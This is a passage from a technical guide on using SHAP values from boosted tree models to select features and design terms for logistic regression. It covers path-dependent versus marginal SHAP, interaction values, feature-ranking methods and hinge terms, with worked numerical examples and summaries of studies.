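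Marginal SHAP is usually the better choice for designing regression terms, because the analyst wants to copy the shapes the trees learned. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proves that if a model is a sum of one curve per feature, marginal SHAP recovers each curve, however strongly the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP is guaranteed to do so only if the features are independent. In the example with the copied feature, a conditional dependence plot for x1 would have a slope of 1, although the model's slope is 2.

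An informative feature can still have a marginal SHAP value near zero, because the trees may have used a closely correlated feature instead. The analyst should look at correlated features together before dropping any of them.

### The default in tree software

If an analyst gives the software only a boosted model, it will usually use a *path-dependent* method, which computes neither marginal nor conditional SHAP. According to the documentation of the SHAP package for Python, the default setting computes marginal SHAP if the analyst supplies background data and uses the path-dependent method otherwise. shapiq, another Python package, also defaults to the path-dependent method.

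This method is the TreeSHAP calculation described above, which weights branches by their shares of training rows. It is fast and needs no background data. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that these weights implicitly treat the feature at a split as independent of the others, so the result is not a true conditional expectation.

The disease example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 90% of those with a fever also have a cough. The predicted risk is still 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, so the average is now 36 and there are 44 points to share out for a patient with both. The tree can split on either symptom first without changing any prediction:

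| Method | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 22 | 22 |
| Conditional | 22 | 22 |
| Path-dependent, fever split first | 38 | 6 |
| Path-dependent, cough split first | 6 | 38 |

When the tree splits on fever first, knowing that a patient has a fever raises the path-dependent expectation from 36 to 72, because 90% of the training rows in that branch have a cough. Knowing that the patient has a cough raises it only to 40, because the algorithm sends half of the weight down the no-fever branch, even though most patients with a cough have a fever. Fever therefore gets (36 + 40)/2 = 38 points, and cough gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6.

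*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the path-dependent method can give different values for two trees that compute the same function, which cannot happen with marginal or conditional SHAP. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions, yet a feature's path-dependent SHAP value is positive in one and negative in the other. Some of these errors probably cancel out in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, but not necessarily all of them, since trees tend to split early on whichever feature predicts best.

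The remedy is to pass background data to the software. In *LLpowershap*, Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024) use the marginal version of TreeSHAP for feature selection because it computes the marginal values exactly. They describe the path-dependent estimates as biased.

### Background data, scale and unseen rows

Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a guide to another explanation package, describes how the marginal algorithm works. The algorithm compares the row being explained with one background row at a time. Suppose an applicant and a background borrower have both missed three payments, but the applicant's loan is five times income and the borrower's is twice income. The two rows take the same branch at every split on missed payments, so that feature gets no credit in this comparison, and loan size relative to income accounts for the whole difference between the two predictions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*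 (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that the final SHAP value is the average over all the background rows.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random ones. These rows are also the baseline for the SHAP values. With a random sample of all borrowers, the values explain why an applicant's prediction differs from the average borrower's, whereas a sample of borrowers who repaid makes the comparison with a typical good customer. Switching samples moves each feature's curve up or down, but can change its shape only if the model has interactions. A random sample of the training rows is a sensible choice here because the regression will be fitted to the same population.

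SHAP values should be on the log-odds scale. The SHAP package uses this scale by default for XGBoost classifiers, but it uses probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. On the probability scale, SHAP values show curves and interactions that a logistic regression does not need. Suppose two yes/no features each add 1 to log-odds of −3. The probability is 4.7% with neither feature, 11.9% with either one, and 26.9% with both. Each feature adds 7.2 percentage points separately, but together they add 22.2, which looks like an interaction of almost 8 points. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale, so adding a product term to the regression would be a mistake.

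The analyst can quickly catch many errors by checking that each row's SHAP values plus the average output equal the model's log-odds for that row. To compare this sum with the predicted probability, the analyst must first convert it with 1/(1 + e^(−sum)).

It is also safer to compute SHAP values on held-out rows, which were not used to train the trees. Madakkatel and Hyppönen added columns of random noise to simulated data and compared SHAP values on training and held-out rows. The values for the noise columns were roughly 1.5 to 4 times lower on the held-out rows, while informative features showed no such drop. Their SHAP values divided up the model's loss, a measure of error that depends on the outcome. Ordinary SHAP values divide up only the prediction, so the difference is probably smaller for them, but an overfitted model can still make noise look important on its training rows.

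Their method sets these rows aside from the training data, using 70% of that data to fit the model, 10% to decide when to stop adding trees and 20% to compute SHAP values. The same split works for designing regression terms. Once the analyst has used plots of some rows to choose terms, those rows are no longer held-out data, so the final test of the regression needs different rows.

### Main effects and shares of interactions

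Each SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with part of its interactions. The exact recipe comes from *functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance), which writes a model as an average plus a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to all the features at once:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

With independent features, the terms are

- f_∅ = v(∅), the average prediction
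- f_i = v({i}) − v(∅), the change from learning feature i alone
- f_ij = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), what the pair adds beyond the two separate changes

Herren and colleagues show that the SHAP value is then

φ_i = f_i + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + …

where each sum covers the interactions that include feature i. A feature keeps all of its main effect, half of each two-way interaction and a third of each three-way interaction.

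Take a model with two yes/no features, A and B, which are independent fair coin flips:

log-odds = −2 + 1.2A + 0.8B + 1.0AB

The average output is −2 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.75. A row with A = B = 1 has log-odds of 1.0. If only A is known, the expected output is −2 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, so the main effect of A is 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85. If only B is known, the expected output is −0.1, so the main effect of B is 0.65. The interaction is 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and each feature gets half of it. The SHAP values are 0.85 + 0.125 = 0.975 for A and 0.65 + 0.125 = 0.775 for B. They add up to 1.75, the difference between the row's log-odds of 1.0 and the average of −0.75.

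The same calculation for all four combinations gives:

| A | B | Log-odds | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.85 | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.725 | −0.775 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.85 | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.975 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.85 | −0.65 | 0.25 | −0.725 | −0.525 |

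In the two rows with A = 1, A has SHAP values of 0.975 and 0.725. An interaction produces this kind of difference, which appears as vertical spread in a dependence plot.

### SHAP interaction values

To separate the two parts, Lundberg and colleagues define the SHAP interaction value of features i and j as

Φ_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

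where S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket measures how much more feature i adds when j is known than when it is not.

The example has no other features, so S can only be the empty set and the weight is 1/2. For A = B = 1, the second bracket equals the interaction, 0.25, so Φ_AB = 0.125. The same calculation gives Φ_BA = 0.125, and the two add up to the total interaction. A's main effect is its SHAP value minus Φ_AB, which is 0.975 − 0.125 = 0.85.

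Software returns these numbers as a matrix for each observation, here with 0.85 and 0.65 on the diagonal and 0.125 in the other two cells. Each row of the matrix sums to one feature's SHAP value. An analyst who reads only one off-diagonal cell will underestimate the interaction by half. Averaging the matrices over many observations can help in picking product terms for the regression.

Computing interaction values for trees means running TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature treated as known and once as unknown, so it takes far longer than computing ordinary SHAP values when there are many features. Seldon supports interaction values only with the path-dependent method, which brings back the problem with correlated features. The shapiq package also offers a marginal version.

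### Why SHAP values are not coefficients

None of the SHAP values in the example equals any of the model's coefficients (1.2, 0.8 and 1.0). A SHAP value measures a distance from the average for a single row, whereas a coefficient is one number for the whole dataset. In this model, the coefficient of A is the effect of switching A from 0 to 1 when B is 0.

Rewriting the same model with centred features shows how the two are related:

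log-odds = −0.75 + 1.7(A − ½) + 1.3(B − ½) + 1.0(A − ½)(B − ½)

The main effect of A is 1.7(A − ½), which is 0.85 or −0.85. The 1.7 is the effect of A averaged over B, or 1.2 + 1.0 × ½. This average depends on the background data. If B were 1 in 90% of the rows, it would be 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, with no change to the model. The interaction is 1.0(A − ½)(B − ½), which is why a coefficient of 1.0 produces an interaction of 0.25 and an interaction value of 0.125.

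Differences between SHAP values are not coefficients either. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds by 2.2 when B is 1 and by 1.2 when B is 0, but it raises A's SHAP value by 1.95 and 1.45, respectively. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5 because SHAP assigns the other half of the interaction to B. A dependence plot therefore shows that an interaction exists but understates its size. The plot is useful for deciding which columns to create, but the regression should estimate their coefficients.

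### When SHAP values describe a model fully

Compare the model above with this one, which has no interaction:

log-odds = −2.5 + 1.95A + 1.55B

Its average output is also −0.75, and at A = B = 1 it also predicts 1.0, with the same SHAP values of 0.975 and 0.775. Nobody could tell from this row's explanation which of the two models produced it. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can even have a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if its shares of them cancel out.

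*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) states the limit as a theorem. SHAP values alone are enough to decide every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has interactions. If the analyst knows that a model has none, 0.975 must be the main effect of A. Otherwise, it could be a main effect of 0.85 plus half of an interaction, or any other combination with the same total.

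The theorem is about conditional SHAP, for which correlation alone can create an interaction. In the earlier example where x2 copies x1 and the model is 2·x1, the conditional version of the ANOVA formula gives both features a main effect of 2·x1 and adds an interaction of −2·x1 to correct the double counting. Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction. In a synergistic interaction, by contrast, features jointly contribute something that they don't contribute separately. *GENERALIZED FUNCTIONAL ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simple formula isolates pure interactions only when features are independent, and develops a decomposition that isolates them when features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that marginal SHAP does not have this problem with additive models.

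As a check, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, with one curve per feature, on the same data. If it predicts as well as the complex model, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. They tried this with a neural network trained on hourly demand for shared bikes. The network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, the additive model left 17.4%, and an additive model with some joint terms left 6.2%. Much of the difference came from how the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Commuters ride at different times from weekend cyclists. The SHAP plot showed this pattern, but mixed with the effects of other features.

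On another dataset, the models predicted which of seven types of tree covers a plot of land. The network was right 80.4% of the time, the additive model 72.4%, and the model with joint terms 82.2%. Enouen and Liu present this as a case of redundancy, because soil type and altitude are correlated. But correlation alone does not stop an additive model from predicting well, so the gap of 8 percentage points between the network and the additive model suggests that some features also act jointly.

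An analyst who has compared boosted models of different depths has already done a version of this check. If trees with one split each predict as well as deeper ones, the analyst can compute marginal SHAP values for the one-split model instead, and each dependence plot will be a single curve. If the deeper trees are clearly better, the analyst will need interaction values too. Pairwise interactions may well be enough, since main effects and two-way interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output in experiments by Ferrere and colleagues.

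## Choosing which features to keep, drop or rework

A regression with 80 coefficients is hard to read, and few analysts will study 80 dependence plots with equal care. SHAP values help analysts shorten the list of features before they study the plots. They can also help identify features that a regression should keep in another form, such as a threshold or a squared term.

### Ranking the features and finding a cut-off

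The usual method is to rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the highest. To decide how many to keep, the analyst fits the simple model with the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and plots its AUC against the number of features. The curve tends to rise steeply and then flatten, and the analyst keeps the features up to the point where it flattens.

AutoScore, a program that builds clinical points scores, works this way, although it ranks features with a random forest rather than SHAP. *AutoScore-Ordinal* (Saffari, Ning and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for outcomes with ordered categories. It ranks the features and fits the scores on 70% of the rows, plots the curve on another 10%, and tests the final score on the remaining 20%. The curve needs separate rows because trying 40 lists of features and picking the best is a form of fitting. The ranking must not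 use the test rows either. *Using Machine Learning to Investigate Predictors of Fasting Blood Glucose* (2026) follows this rule, ranking features on the development data alone and using SHAP values from the test set only to interpret the finished model.

The plot should show the regression's AUC. A curve for the boosted model shows how many features the trees need, but the regression may need different ones.

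### From 87 features to ten

Schwartz and colleagues tried this kind of selection on the LendingClub loans. After encoding, they had 87 features. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, which resembles real use, since a lender always fits a model to old loans and applies it to new ones. About 20% of the loans ended in default. With all the features, the three models they started from were close together:

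| Model | AUC on the later loans |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6653 |
| XGBoost | 0.6687 |
| EBM | 0.6744 |

They ranked the features by XGBoost's SHAP values and fitted EBMs and PLTR models to the top-ranked ones, adding more each time. Performance hardly improved beyond ten features.

They also checked whether correlated features were taking up places in the original top 20. They looked for highly correlated pairs among the top 25 and removed the lower-ranked feature of each pair, unless it was in the top ten, until they had a revised list of 20. The revised list raised AUC only slightly, from 0.6720 to 0.6725 for the EBM and from 0.6641 to 0.6658 for XGBoost.

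SHAP contributed little here, since an analyst could have reached almost the same shortlist without fitting a boosted model. Schwartz and colleagues also put all the features on a common scale and ranked them by the size of their logistic regression coefficients. Nine of the top ten features were the same as in the SHAP ranking. Both lists began with credit score and loan amount, followed by income and debt-to-income ratio in one order or the other.

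That is expected when XGBoost leads the regression by only 0.0034. For a linear model, mean absolute SHAP is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean, which is nearly the same as a standardized coefficient. The two rankings can differ much only if the trees have found curved relationships or interactions. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026), which includes an application to credit data, also compared SHAP values with a model's own coefficients as measures of importance, and the vast majority of comparisons were ties.

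The study is weaker evidence for the procedure as a whole. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune XGBoost extensively or refit the logistic regression on the ten features. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they seem to have chosen the number of features using the same loans they used for the final scores. The effect is probably small because the curve is so flat.

### Using noise to set the cut-off

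A *random probe* gives a firmer rule than judging where a curve flattens. The analyst adds a column of random numbers, refits the boosted model, and drops every real feature that ranks below the random column. The random column usually gets some importance because it separates a few of the training rows well by chance.

A single noise column may score unusually high or low by chance, so *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) repeats the test. Each run adds a new random column, trains on 80% of the rows and computes SHAP values on the rest. The method starts with ten runs and adds more if a statistical calculation shows that ten are too few. By default, it keeps a feature only if the feature's mean absolute SHAP in every run exceeds the random column's average across runs.

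BorutaShap, an earlier method, makes a shuffled copy of every column, and a real feature has to score higher than the best-scoring copy. This takes longer but has an advantage for yes/no features. A column of random decimals gives a tree thousands of places to split, whereas a yes/no column gives it only one, so a weak but genuine yes/no feature may score lower than the random column. A shuffled copy has the same values as the original, which makes the comparison fairer.

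Verhaeghe and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 20 to 500 features. In settings up to 250 features with half of them informative, it found all the informative features and selected few noise columns. With 500 features, 450 of them informative, it found only about 38% of the informative ones. Repeating the search without the features already selected raised this to 73%. On Madelon, a benchmark dataset with 500 features, their method kept 22 features and BorutaShap kept 10.

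A probe removes only noise. A duplicate feature is still informative, so it passes, which is why Verhaeghe and colleagues left duplicates out of their simulation. With hundreds of thousands of rows, even very weak features will rank above a random column. The probe is therefore a good first filter, but it will rarely leave few enough features for a points score.

### Regressing the outcome on the SHAP values

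*shap-select* (Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to decide which features to keep. It trains the boosted model on one set of rows, computes the model's SHAP values on a second set, and fits a linear or logistic regression that predicts the second set's outcomes from those values.

If the boosted model were perfect, every coefficient would be 1, because the SHAP values would already add up to the right prediction. A negative coefficient means the feature's SHAP values tend to push predictions the wrong way on new rows, so the method drops the feature. It also drops features whose coefficients are positive but not statistically significant, at the 5% level by default.

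Correlated features can each appear insignificant, as two identical features would, and dropping them all would lose the information they share. The method therefore removes only the feature with the lowest t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error), refits the regression, and repeats. It is quick because it fits the boosted model only once.

Kraev and colleagues tested it on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The test set was 20% of the data, and the final model was XGBoost each time. Their accuracy figures convert into these numbers of errors:

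| Selection method | Features kept | Errors in about 57,000 test transactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 |
| Recursive elimination | 15 | 25 |
| Top 15 by absolute SHAP | 15 | 23 |
| shap-select | 6 | 23 |
| Boruta | 11 | 21 |

Six features did as well as 30, but the methods differ by at most four transactions, far too few to rank them. Kraev and colleagues also set the number of features in advance, at 15, for two of the methods. Most of the features were principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction, so the data were a weak test of how the method handles correlation.

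The p-values are only a rough guide, because after several rounds of dropping the weakest feature, the remaining features look more significant than they are. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) develops tests that account for this kind of selection in a related method, which is based on how much each feature reduces the error.

A significant coefficient in this regression shows that the curve the trees learned for a feature is useful, but the raw column may still not help a linear model.

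### Where a ranking misleads

Correlation between features is the most common problem. If a feature has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.30 and the analyst adds a near-copy of it, the trees may use the two about equally, leaving each with about 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.20, the analyst would drop both. The analyst can avoid this by adding up the SHAP values of closely correlated features in each row, ranking the group as one feature, and then choosing a member to keep. Measuring importance by removing a feature and refitting does not solve the problem. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction* points out that the remaining feature compensates for the one removed, so both can look unimportant.

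Categories cause a similar problem. Most software uses one-hot encoding, which turns a category into several yes/no columns, and each column gets its own SHAP values. In the LendingClub ranking, the top ten features come from only eight variables, because "rents" and "has a mortgage" both describe home ownership and two other features are loan purposes. New York is the only state on the list. If the regression keeps only "rents", it compares renters with everyone else and treats homeowners with and without a mortgage as one group.

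To measure the importance of a feature split across several columns, analysts can add up the columns' SHAP values within each row before taking absolute values and averaging across rows. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) does this with four home-ownership columns, for both a logistic regression and XGBoost. If a borrower has +0.20 for one column and −0.15 for another, home ownership moved the prediction by 0.05, but taking absolute values before adding would give 0.35.

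Rare features are easy to miss because mean absolute SHAP is an average over all rows. For a yes/no feature with coefficient β that is present in a share p of the rows, and no interactions, it equals 2βp(1 − p) when β is positive. Compare two such features:

| | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Share of rows | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Applied online | 0.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

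The numbers are invented, but a lender would rather know about the bankruptcy. Sorting the features again by their largest or 99th-percentile SHAP values brings features like this one to the top.

In *A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) built points scores for death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge, using 388,576 hospital stays and 41 candidate variables. A random forest ranked metastatic cancer, which 7.4% of the patients had, only 16th. The plot of AUC against the number of variables seemed to flatten after six, since the seventh raised AUC by just 0.2%. Adding metastatic cancer as the 16th variable then raised it by 1.8%, an increase that a plot ending at ten variables would have missed.

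They then ranked the variables by a Shapley-based measure averaged over 350 logistic regressions that fitted almost equally well. Metastatic cancer came second:

| Points score | Variables | AUC on test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Random-forest ranking | 6 | 0.739 |
| Random-forest ranking | 16 | 0.759 |
| Ranking from logistic regressions | 6 | 0.756 |

Ning and colleagues changed both the model used to rank features and the measure of importance, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Still, it suggests that a ranking from trees can be a poor guide to choosing features for a regression.

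The opposite also happens, when a feature is valuable to the trees and nearly useless to the regression in its raw form. The U-shaped effect of BMI in Lundberg and colleagues' simulation is an example. A straight line through the U is almost flat, so adding raw BMI would hardly change the regression's AUC, and the analyst might discard one of the only two features that affected the outcome. For this reason it helps to set the two models' rankings side by side:

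| Mean absolute SHAP in the boosted model | Coefficient in the regression, on a common scale | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Keep, and check the dependence plot for bends |
| High | Near zero | Rework: look for a U-shape, a threshold or an interaction |
| Low | Large | Check whether it stands in for a curve or a correlated feature |
| Low | Near zero | Drop, unless it is rare and matters for a few rows |

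### The case against Shapley values for selection

In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue that the properties that make Shapley values a fair division of credit can work against the goals of feature selection. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all possible sets of features, whereas the final model contains only one set.

Shapley values can make redundant features look worth keeping. Suppose three features score 3, 7 and 10 on their own, and any group scores as much as its best member. Using the third feature alone gives the full score of 10, but the first two still get Shapley values of 1 and 3, compared with 6 for the third.

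The average can also rank features in the wrong order. Suppose B and C are copies of each other that score 7, whether alone or together, and A scores 0 alone but raises the score to 10 when combined with either or both of them. The Shapley values are then 2 for A and 4 each for B and C. An analyst who keeps the top two features would choose B and C, which score 7, even though A and B would score 10.

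*Feature Importance* (2023) questions the axioms on similar grounds, asking why importance should refer to all submodels and what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Shapley values can also give importance to irrelevant features, which undermines their use in feature selection.

A low SHAP value can also mislead. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a marginal SHAP value of zero in every row of the data even though the model clearly depends on it. The model's outputs for combinations of values that never occur can cancel out the feature's real effect. The paper's example uses a specially constructed function, and a boosted model is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation by accident.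 Still, the analyst can easily guard against the problem by shuffling each column separately before computing the SHAP values. A small average then guarantees that the model's predictions barely depend on the feature.

One defence of SHAP ranking is that it only has to produce a shortlist, because the analyst will refit the regression anyway. *φ-Table* (2025), which summarises a complex model in a table of coefficients, uses mean absolute SHAP as a "screening mechanism" to choose the features for a second-stage regression. In the taxi example, the refit would show that the first two features add nothing, and a lasso penalty would remove them.

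This reply deals with features that rank too high, but not with those that rank too low, such as feature A, which would never reach the refit. The analyst should therefore pass on more features than seem necessary, perhaps 25 when ten seem to be enough, and then try adding back some of the discarded ones. When Saffari and colleagues replaced the third-ranked variable in an eight-variable score with the one ranked 14th, the average AUC rose from 0.758 to 0.793.

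If the ranking is used only to screen features, it doesn't have to come from SHAP either. *Local MDI+* (2025) proposes another importance measure for tree models, and models retrained on the features selected by this measure predicted better than those retrained on the features selected by TreeSHAP.

### Reworking features with a language model

Luo, Bäck and van Stein (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering*, automated the cycle of creating features, checking them with SHAP and revising them. In their method, SHAPEvo-FE, a large language model writes short Python programs that compute new columns from the original ones. Each program's score is the cross-validated score of an XGBoost model trained on the result. In each round, the language model revises each of the five current programs, and the method keeps the best five of the resulting ten. This continues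 until the language model has written 200 programs.

Each request for a revision includes a report based on SHAP values. The method divides each column's mean absolute SHAP by the total for all columns and labels the new columns by their share:

| Share of total mean absolute SHAP | Label |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | Keep |
| 1% to 5% | Refine |
| Less than 1% | Replace |

The report also lists the five pairs of features that interact most strongly and marks new columns whose correlation with an original column is above 0.9. In one run on heart-disease data, the language model received a program with ten new columns. It left the four "keep" columns unchanged, dropped the three labelled "replace", and added two products suggested in the report. Cross-validated accuracy rose from 0.866 to 0.873.

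Luo and colleagues used 22 datasets and three language models to compare SHAPEvo-FE with LLM-FE, an earlier method that shows the language model only the code and scores of previous programs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LLM-FE took 180 programs on the median dataset to reach its final cross-validated score, which SHAPEvo-FE matched after 38. With Claude Haiku 5.5, LLM-FE took 186 programs and SHAPEvo-FE took 62.

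A control version without the SHAP report shows how much of this came from the feedback. On the curve averaged over all datasets, DeepSeek reached LLM-FE's final level after 97 programs without the report and 53 with it. Haiku took 131 programs without it and 61 with it. The report made no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, which reused 39% of the columns labelled "keep" and 36% of those labelled "replace". Haiku reused 68% of the "keep" columns and 3.5% of the "replace" columns. Without the report, it reused both kinds at almost the same rate, so the labels caused the difference.

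SHAPEvo-FE and LLM-FE had roughly equal accuracy on held-out data. Their scores were within 0.01 of each other on 13 of the 22 datasets with DeepSeek and 15 with Haiku, and SHAPEvo-FE scored higher on most of the rest. The held-out scores had stopped improving after about 25 programs, so on these datasets the feedback saved time and computing costs more than it improved predictions. The final model was always XGBoost, so the experiment tests whether SHAP feedback helps in the search for features, not whether those features would improve a linear or logistic regression.

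An analyst who applies the three labels to hand-made columns should adjust the thresholds to the number of columns. The shares add up to 100%, so with 50 columns the average share is 2% and most columns cannot qualify as "keep". Luo and colleagues also tried keeping only the smallest set of new columns that together held 80% of the new columns' total credit. This pruning changed the held-out score by no more than 0.01 on at least 18 of 21 datasets, whichever method and language model had produced the columns.

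## Turning attribution curves into terms of a regression

The analyst uses the SHAP dependence plot of each shortlisted feature to decide what form the feature should take in the regression. The new term has to reproduce the shape that the dots trace from left to right. Their overall height doesn't matter, because the regression's constant absorbs it.

A SHAP value is the height of the attribution curve, which is easy to confuse with its slope. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the SHAP value at a point is unrelated to the model's gradient there. For example, a patient whose age has a SHAP value of +0.6 may be on a flat stretch of the curve, where another year would change nothing.

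### From shapes to terms

| Shape of the plot | Term to try | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | The raw column | Missed payments |
| Steep at first, then flatter and flatter | Logarithm | Income |
| A jump between two level stretches | A column that holds 1 above the threshold | Loan above four times income |
| Level, then sloping | Hinge: max(x − k, 0) | Risk that rises only after age 50 |
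| U-shape, or several smooth bends | Squared term or spline | BMI |
| Categories at a few distinct heights | Merged categories | Loan purpose |
| Rows with missing values at a height of their own | A column that holds 1 if the value is missing | A blood test |

A quick test for a logarithmic curve is whether each doubling of the feature changes its SHAP value by the same amount. If the SHAP value of income is +0.4 at 20,000, +0.2 at 40,000, 0 at 80,000 and −0.2 at 160,000, each doubling lowers it by 0.2. The curve is then a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income, so one coefficient is enough to represent it in the regression.

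A hinge is 0 up to the point k and increases by 1 for each unit past it. If the raw column is also in the model, the hinge's coefficient is the change in slope at k. A spline joins several curved pieces smoothly at chosen points, called knots. It can follow almost any smooth curve, but its coefficients mean little individually, so people have to read it as a plot.

For missing values, the analyst fills the gaps with a constant and adds the indicator column. Suppose the rows with no recorded income have an average SHAP value of +0.35, and the analyst fills in the median income, where the curve is at +0.05. The indicator must supply the other 0.30. Because its coefficient depends on the fill value, that value is worth recording with the model.

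Some software picks the shape automatically. *CLE-SH* (2024) fits a straight line, a quadratic and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to each dependence plot and keeps the best fit, which was most often the sigmoid. A logistic regression can't estimate a sigmoid's position and steepness as ordinary coefficients, but two hinges give nearly the same shape. The flat ends of some of those sigmoids may also come from the trees, which can't continue a slope beyond their last split.

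The same comparison can check an existing regression. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, does this for 2.5 million car loans. It uses partial dependence, an older way to plot a feature's effect, which sets the feature to one value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The bank's modellers had used joined line segments for one variable, and the XGBoost curve ran close to them. They had used a straight line for another, but the XGBoost curve fell until the variable reached zero and then rose, which is a good reason to reconsider the straight line.

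### Spread, thin data and jagged steps

Vertical spread in the plot comes from interactions with other features, so the analyst needs a line through the middle of the points to see the shape of the feature's own effect. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) draw this line by splitting the feature's range into 20 bins with about equal numbers of rows, averaging the SHAP values in each bin, and joining the averages. They merge any bin with fewer than ten rows.

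If the dots' spread around the middle line is small compared with the line's rise, a term in one feature will capture most of the effect. Sometimes the dots form two bands, such as one that climbs for borrowers with short credit histories and one that stays level for everyone else. The middle line then fits neither group, and the analyst should look for a product term before choosing a curve.

The curve is less reliable at the ends of the plot because few rows lie there. If only a handful of borrowers are over 85, two defaults among them can bend it sharply. The banking overview advises caution in the tails and describes a common practice of cutting off about 1% of the data at the boundary before drawing the curve. The curve can also level off at the ends while the risk keeps rising, because a tree gives every row beyond its last split the same value.

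Small steps along the curve are usually an artefact too, because the position of each split depends on the sample. Refitting the boosted model on a few random resamples and overlaying the curves will show which steps persist. A jump at exactly age 65 may be real if people retire or change insurer then. Small jumps at 57.5 and 61.5 that disappear in the next resample are noise, and a single sloping line should replace both.

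If the curve dips at some point, implying that one more missed payment makes default less likely, the analyst can check whether the model's accuracy depends on the dip. Most boosting software can force a feature's effect to only rise or only fall. If the model is refitted with that constraint and accuracy on held-out data doesn't drop, the dip wasn't needed.

### An example with age

Take an invented model of death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The SHAP value for age is flat at −0.3 up to age 50, climbs steadily to +0.6 at 75, and is flat after that. Two hinges reproduce this curve in one column:

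age term = max(age − 50, 0) − max(age − 75, 0)

The column is 0 up to the hinge at 50, increases by 1 per year after that, and stays at 25 beyond the hinge at 75. The curve rises by 0.9 over those 25 years, which gives a provisional slope of 0.9/25 = 0.036 log-odds per year. An increase of ten years within that range multiplies the odds by e^0.36, or about 1.43.

| Age | Age term | Age term × 0.036 | SHAP value in the plot |
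|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| 85 | 25 | 0.90 | +0.60 |

The last two columns differ by 0.3 in every row, and the regression's constant takes care of that.

This column assumes that risk levels off at 75. With few patients over 75, the analyst may prefer to enter the two hinges as separate columns. A plateau would give them coefficients of about 0.036 and −0.036. If the coefficient of the hinge at 75 is near zero instead, risk keeps rising at the same rate and the plateau was an artifact of the trees.

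### Why the coefficient has to come from the outcome

The 0.036 is useful for checking the result, but it shouldn't go into the model. The analyst should estimate the coefficient by fitting the regression to the actual deaths.

Boosting shrinks each tree's contribution and stops before it has fitted the training data completely, so its curves tend to be flatter than the underlying relationships. The slope in the data might be 0.045. The regression also uses different features from the boosted model. If the trees used a measure of kidney function, which declines with age, and the regression leaves it out, the coefficient for age will absorb part of that measure's effect, just as the coefficient for men in Sidebotham and Jones's weight model grew when height was missing. And if age interacts with other features, their SHAP values include part of its effect. A slope copied from the curve also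 has no standard error.

Selbæk and Hammer measured part of this. They added up a model's partial dependence curves, first as drawn and then with a fitted coefficient on each curve, and compared how well the two sums reproduced the model's predictions on new rows. In simulated data with independent features, the coefficients made almost no difference. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.6, the coefficients improved the R² for gradient boosting by 4.8%, and at 0.85 by 7.1%. For a neural network at 0.85, the gain was 59%. Since the target was the model's own output, these figures don't include any gain from correcting the model's errors.

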